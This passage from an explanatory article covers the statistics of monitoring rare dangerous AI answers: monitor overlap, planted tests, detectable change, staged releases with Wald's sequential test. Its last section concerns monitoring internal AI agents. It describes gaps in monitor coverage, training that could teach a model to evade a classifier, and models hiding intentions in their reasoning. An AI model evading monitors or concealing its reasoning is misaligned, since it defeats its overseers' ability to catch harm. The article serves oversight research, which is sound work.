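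This works only if the monitors miss crises independently, and they rarely do, since both tend to catch open statements of suicidal intent and miss vague hints. If the overlap were 3,400 instead of 3,150, the estimated total would be about 4,630, and the developer would conclude that both monitors had missed about 30 crises when the true number was 400. The estimate also leaves out any crises that neither monitor could ever recognize, such as those expressed in a private code. If the developer builds the second monitor specifically to find what the first one misses, the overlap is instead too small and the estimated total too high.

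Finally, the developer can plant test cases by sending known crisis conversations through the live system. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If the monitor flags 930 of 1,000 planted conversations, its sensitivity to that kind of conversation is about 93%. Like any enriched test set, planted cases contain only dangers that somebody thought of, so this figure probably overstates the monitor's sensitivity to real crises.

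Planted cases are most useful for discovering that a monitor isn't running at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with building biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document in which Anthropic disclosed the gap, notes that the company had not discovered it earlier. A classifier that is off raises no alarms, which looks the same as traffic with nothing to find. A planted request each day could have exposed the problem within a day if it took the same route through Anthropic's systems as the contractors' chats.

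### The smallest change that a developer can detect

Even a biased measurement can show that something has changed, as long as the bias stays the same. Pinterest compares the average of its latest seven daily estimates with the average of seven earlier ones, and alerts an employee when the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. If σ is the standard error of one day's estimate, then

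smallest detectable change ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/7) × σ ≈ 1.5σ

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size. The square root reflects the comparison of two seven-day averages. For the assistant's 100 dangerous answers a day, and with perfect grading, the formula gives:

| Conversations graded each day | Standard error of one day's estimate | Smallest detectable change |
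|---|---:|---:|
| All 10 million | 10 | 15% |
| 1 million at random | 32 | 47% |
| 40,000 with the best weighted split | 112 | 168% |
| 40,000 at random | 158 | 236% |

Even a complete count can't reliably reveal a change of less than 15% from one week to the next, because the number of failures varies by chance. With 40,000 labels, the number of dangerous answers could double without the developer noticing. (The last two rows are rough because so few failures enter each sample.)

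Dobi and colleagues treat the formula as a best case because it assumes each day's error is independent of the next. If errors on neighboring days had a correlation of 0.3, and errors on days further apart had none, the 15% in the first row would rise to about 18%. Pinterest therefore checks its thresholds against past fluctuations. A developer who tracks 20 kinds of failure this way should expect about one false alarm a week.

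Weekly averages are awkward when failures are very scarce. If experts label 40,000 random conversations a day, they find a failure only every two and a half days on average. The developer can instead chart the number of labeled conversations between one failure and the next, as hospitals do for rare infections. At a constant failure rate *p*, the chance that the next failure arrives within *g* conversations is

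1 − (1 − *p*)^*g*

In the running example, the average gap between failures is 100,000 conversations, but about one gap in ten is shorter than 10,500, so a single short gap is much weaker evidence of change than ten gaps together. Suppose the developer investigates whenever ten failures arrive within 542,000 labeled conversations, about two weeks' work. An unchanged model would trigger an investigation in 5% of such runs of ten, and a model whose failure rate had doubled would do so in 64%. An unusually long gap is also worth investigating, because the grader may have stopped recognizing failures.

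### A worse model, different users or a different grader

A rise from 100 to 150 measured failures a day could have several causes. The model might now fail in 3% of crises instead of 2%, or the number of crises might have risen from 5,000 to 7,500. Or the grader might be wrongly flagging 5 more conversations in every million.

To tell these apart, the developer can keep a set of old answers for the current grader to grade again, and a set of old conversations for the live model to answer again:

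| Cause of the rise | Failures among saved answers | Failures in new answers to saved conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Different grader | Change | Change |
| Worse model | No change | Rise |
| Different users | No change | No change |

These sets have to be large. The developer would need up to about 3,800 saved crisis conversations for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%. Detecting an increase of 5 false positives per million would take millions of saved answers, so it is easier to have experts read the flagged conversations and check whether they confirm a smaller share than before. The grader might also make more mistakes only on a new model's writing style, which the developer couldn't detect with old answers. If the grader's results on both sets stay the same, the developer can check whether users have changed by estimating the prevalence of crisis again.

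Labeling more posts doesn't always help, because in many of Pinterest's policy areas, daily fluctuations come less from sampling error than from inconsistent judgments about borderline posts and changes in what people post. When a widely viewed violating post appears in the sample several days in a row, experts decide whether it reflects an unclear policy, a new threat or a labeling mistake, since each calls for a different response.

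OpenAI's replay study suggests that when a failure rate changes, a developer should consider both users and models as possible causes. Failure rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than between models, but Williams and colleagues found the opposite in the categories that varied most.

### Releasing a model to 1% of traffic

Developers often give a new model to a small share of users first. This limits the damage if something goes wrong and provides the first measurement of how the model behaves with people who are responding to its own answers.

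With 1% of the assistant's traffic, the new model handles 100,000 conversations a day and gives about one dangerous answer if it fails as often as the old one. After three days and 300,000 conversations without a failure, the rule of three puts the new model's failure rate below about 1 in 100,000, assuming any failure would have been noticed. That limit still allows 100 dangerous answers a day after a full release. At the same share of traffic, it would take about 110 days without a failure to show that the model meets the earlier target of 1 in 3.65 million. Three days are also too few to reveal harms that build up over weeks, such as emotional reliance.

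The developer should choose at random which 1% of users get the new model. Volunteers who try new features early may be less likely to be in crisis, or more likely to test the model's limits. Random assignment also provides a comparison with the old model over the same days, so a news event that sends more people in crisis to the assistant affects both groups. Assigning users is better than assigning individual conversations, because someone who switches between models can carry the effects of one into a conversation with the other.

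A small release can quickly reveal a large increase in danger. A model that had become ten times as dangerous would give about ten dangerous answers on the first day, and the chance of seeing at least four would be 99%. That chance is 1.9% for an unchanged model, but still only 14% for one that had become twice as dangerous.

### Deciding when to stop

Stopping whenever a day brings four failures is reasonable for one day, but over two weeks an unchanged model would have a 24% chance of triggering the rule at least once. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method in the 1940s that allows continuous checking. To compare an unchanged rate with a doubled one, the developer calculates

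evidence ratio = 2^*k* × e^(−*μ*)

where *k* is the number of failures so far and *μ* is the number expected at the old rate. Each failure doubles the ratio, and each clean conversation lowers it slightly. To keep both kinds of mistake to about 5%, the developer halts the release if the ratio rises above 19 and expands it if the ratio falls below 1/19. Three clean days give e^(−3), or about 1/20, which is just enough to expand.

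Most releases would take longer, because even an unchanged model usually fails at least once in three days. By Wald's approximations, the test would last about nine days on average for an unchanged model and seven for one that was twice as dangerous. In those seven days, the worse model would give about 14 people a dangerous answer, seven more than the old model would have.

The test needs about 14 failures to reach a decision, whatever the size of the release. It would take seven days at 1% of traffic and less than two hours at full traffic. The smaller release helps because people need time to grade answers and act on them. If grading took a day, the worse model would give another 200 dangerous answers in that time at full traffic and another two at 1%.

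These are real people, and they usually don't know they are part of a measurement. A developer therefore has a duty to learn what it can from enriched tests and replay first, and to keep protections such as a crisis banner working whichever model answers. It could also keep users at known high risk on the old model, but the results would then not apply to them. In clinical trials, an independent committee often watches the results and can recommend stopping early. A similar committee would take the decision about stopping away from the team that wants to launch.

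Waiting can also harm people. If the new model halved the number of dangerous answers, holding it at 1% of traffic for a week would mean about 350 people got dangerous answers that a full release would have prevented. The developer doesn't know in advance whether the new model is safer, so it should write down the rules for both halting and expanding before the release begins.

### Monitoring agents inside AI companies

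OpenAI and Anthropic also monitor AI agents that their own staff use, where a rare failure could delete data or breach security. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents supplied the counts of serious misbehavior described earlier. Interpreting any such count requires knowing how much of the traffic the monitor reads. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or on models that match or exceed it.

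A monitor's overall sensitivity falls when it doesn't read all the traffic. If it caught 90% of the misbehavior in the traffic it read, and misbehavior were equally common elsewhere, it would catch between 68% and 85% of all misbehavior. The real figure could be lower if agents misbehave more in the unmonitored traffic. An audit of the eligible traffic can't show whether they do, because it never samples the rest.

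Anthropic's system includes offline monitoring, which checks agents' actions after the fact. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. The company also paused some of its riskier training on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor that training. It modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. If training penalized only the misbehavior that a monitor caught, the model could learn to misbehave in ways the monitor missed. There would then be fewer alarms but just as many failures.

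OpenAI's monitoring could also miss more deception as models change. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning. Future models might omit important steps or learn to hide their intentions, and an audit of an earlier model's traffic would then overstate the monitor's sensitivity on the newer ones.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers tests of its offline monitoring as well as measures that block actions before they cause harm. It acknowledges that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than Anthropic expects. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The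 reviewers were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their doubts reflect their judgment of its evidence, not a new estimate of the monitor's sensitivity. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.
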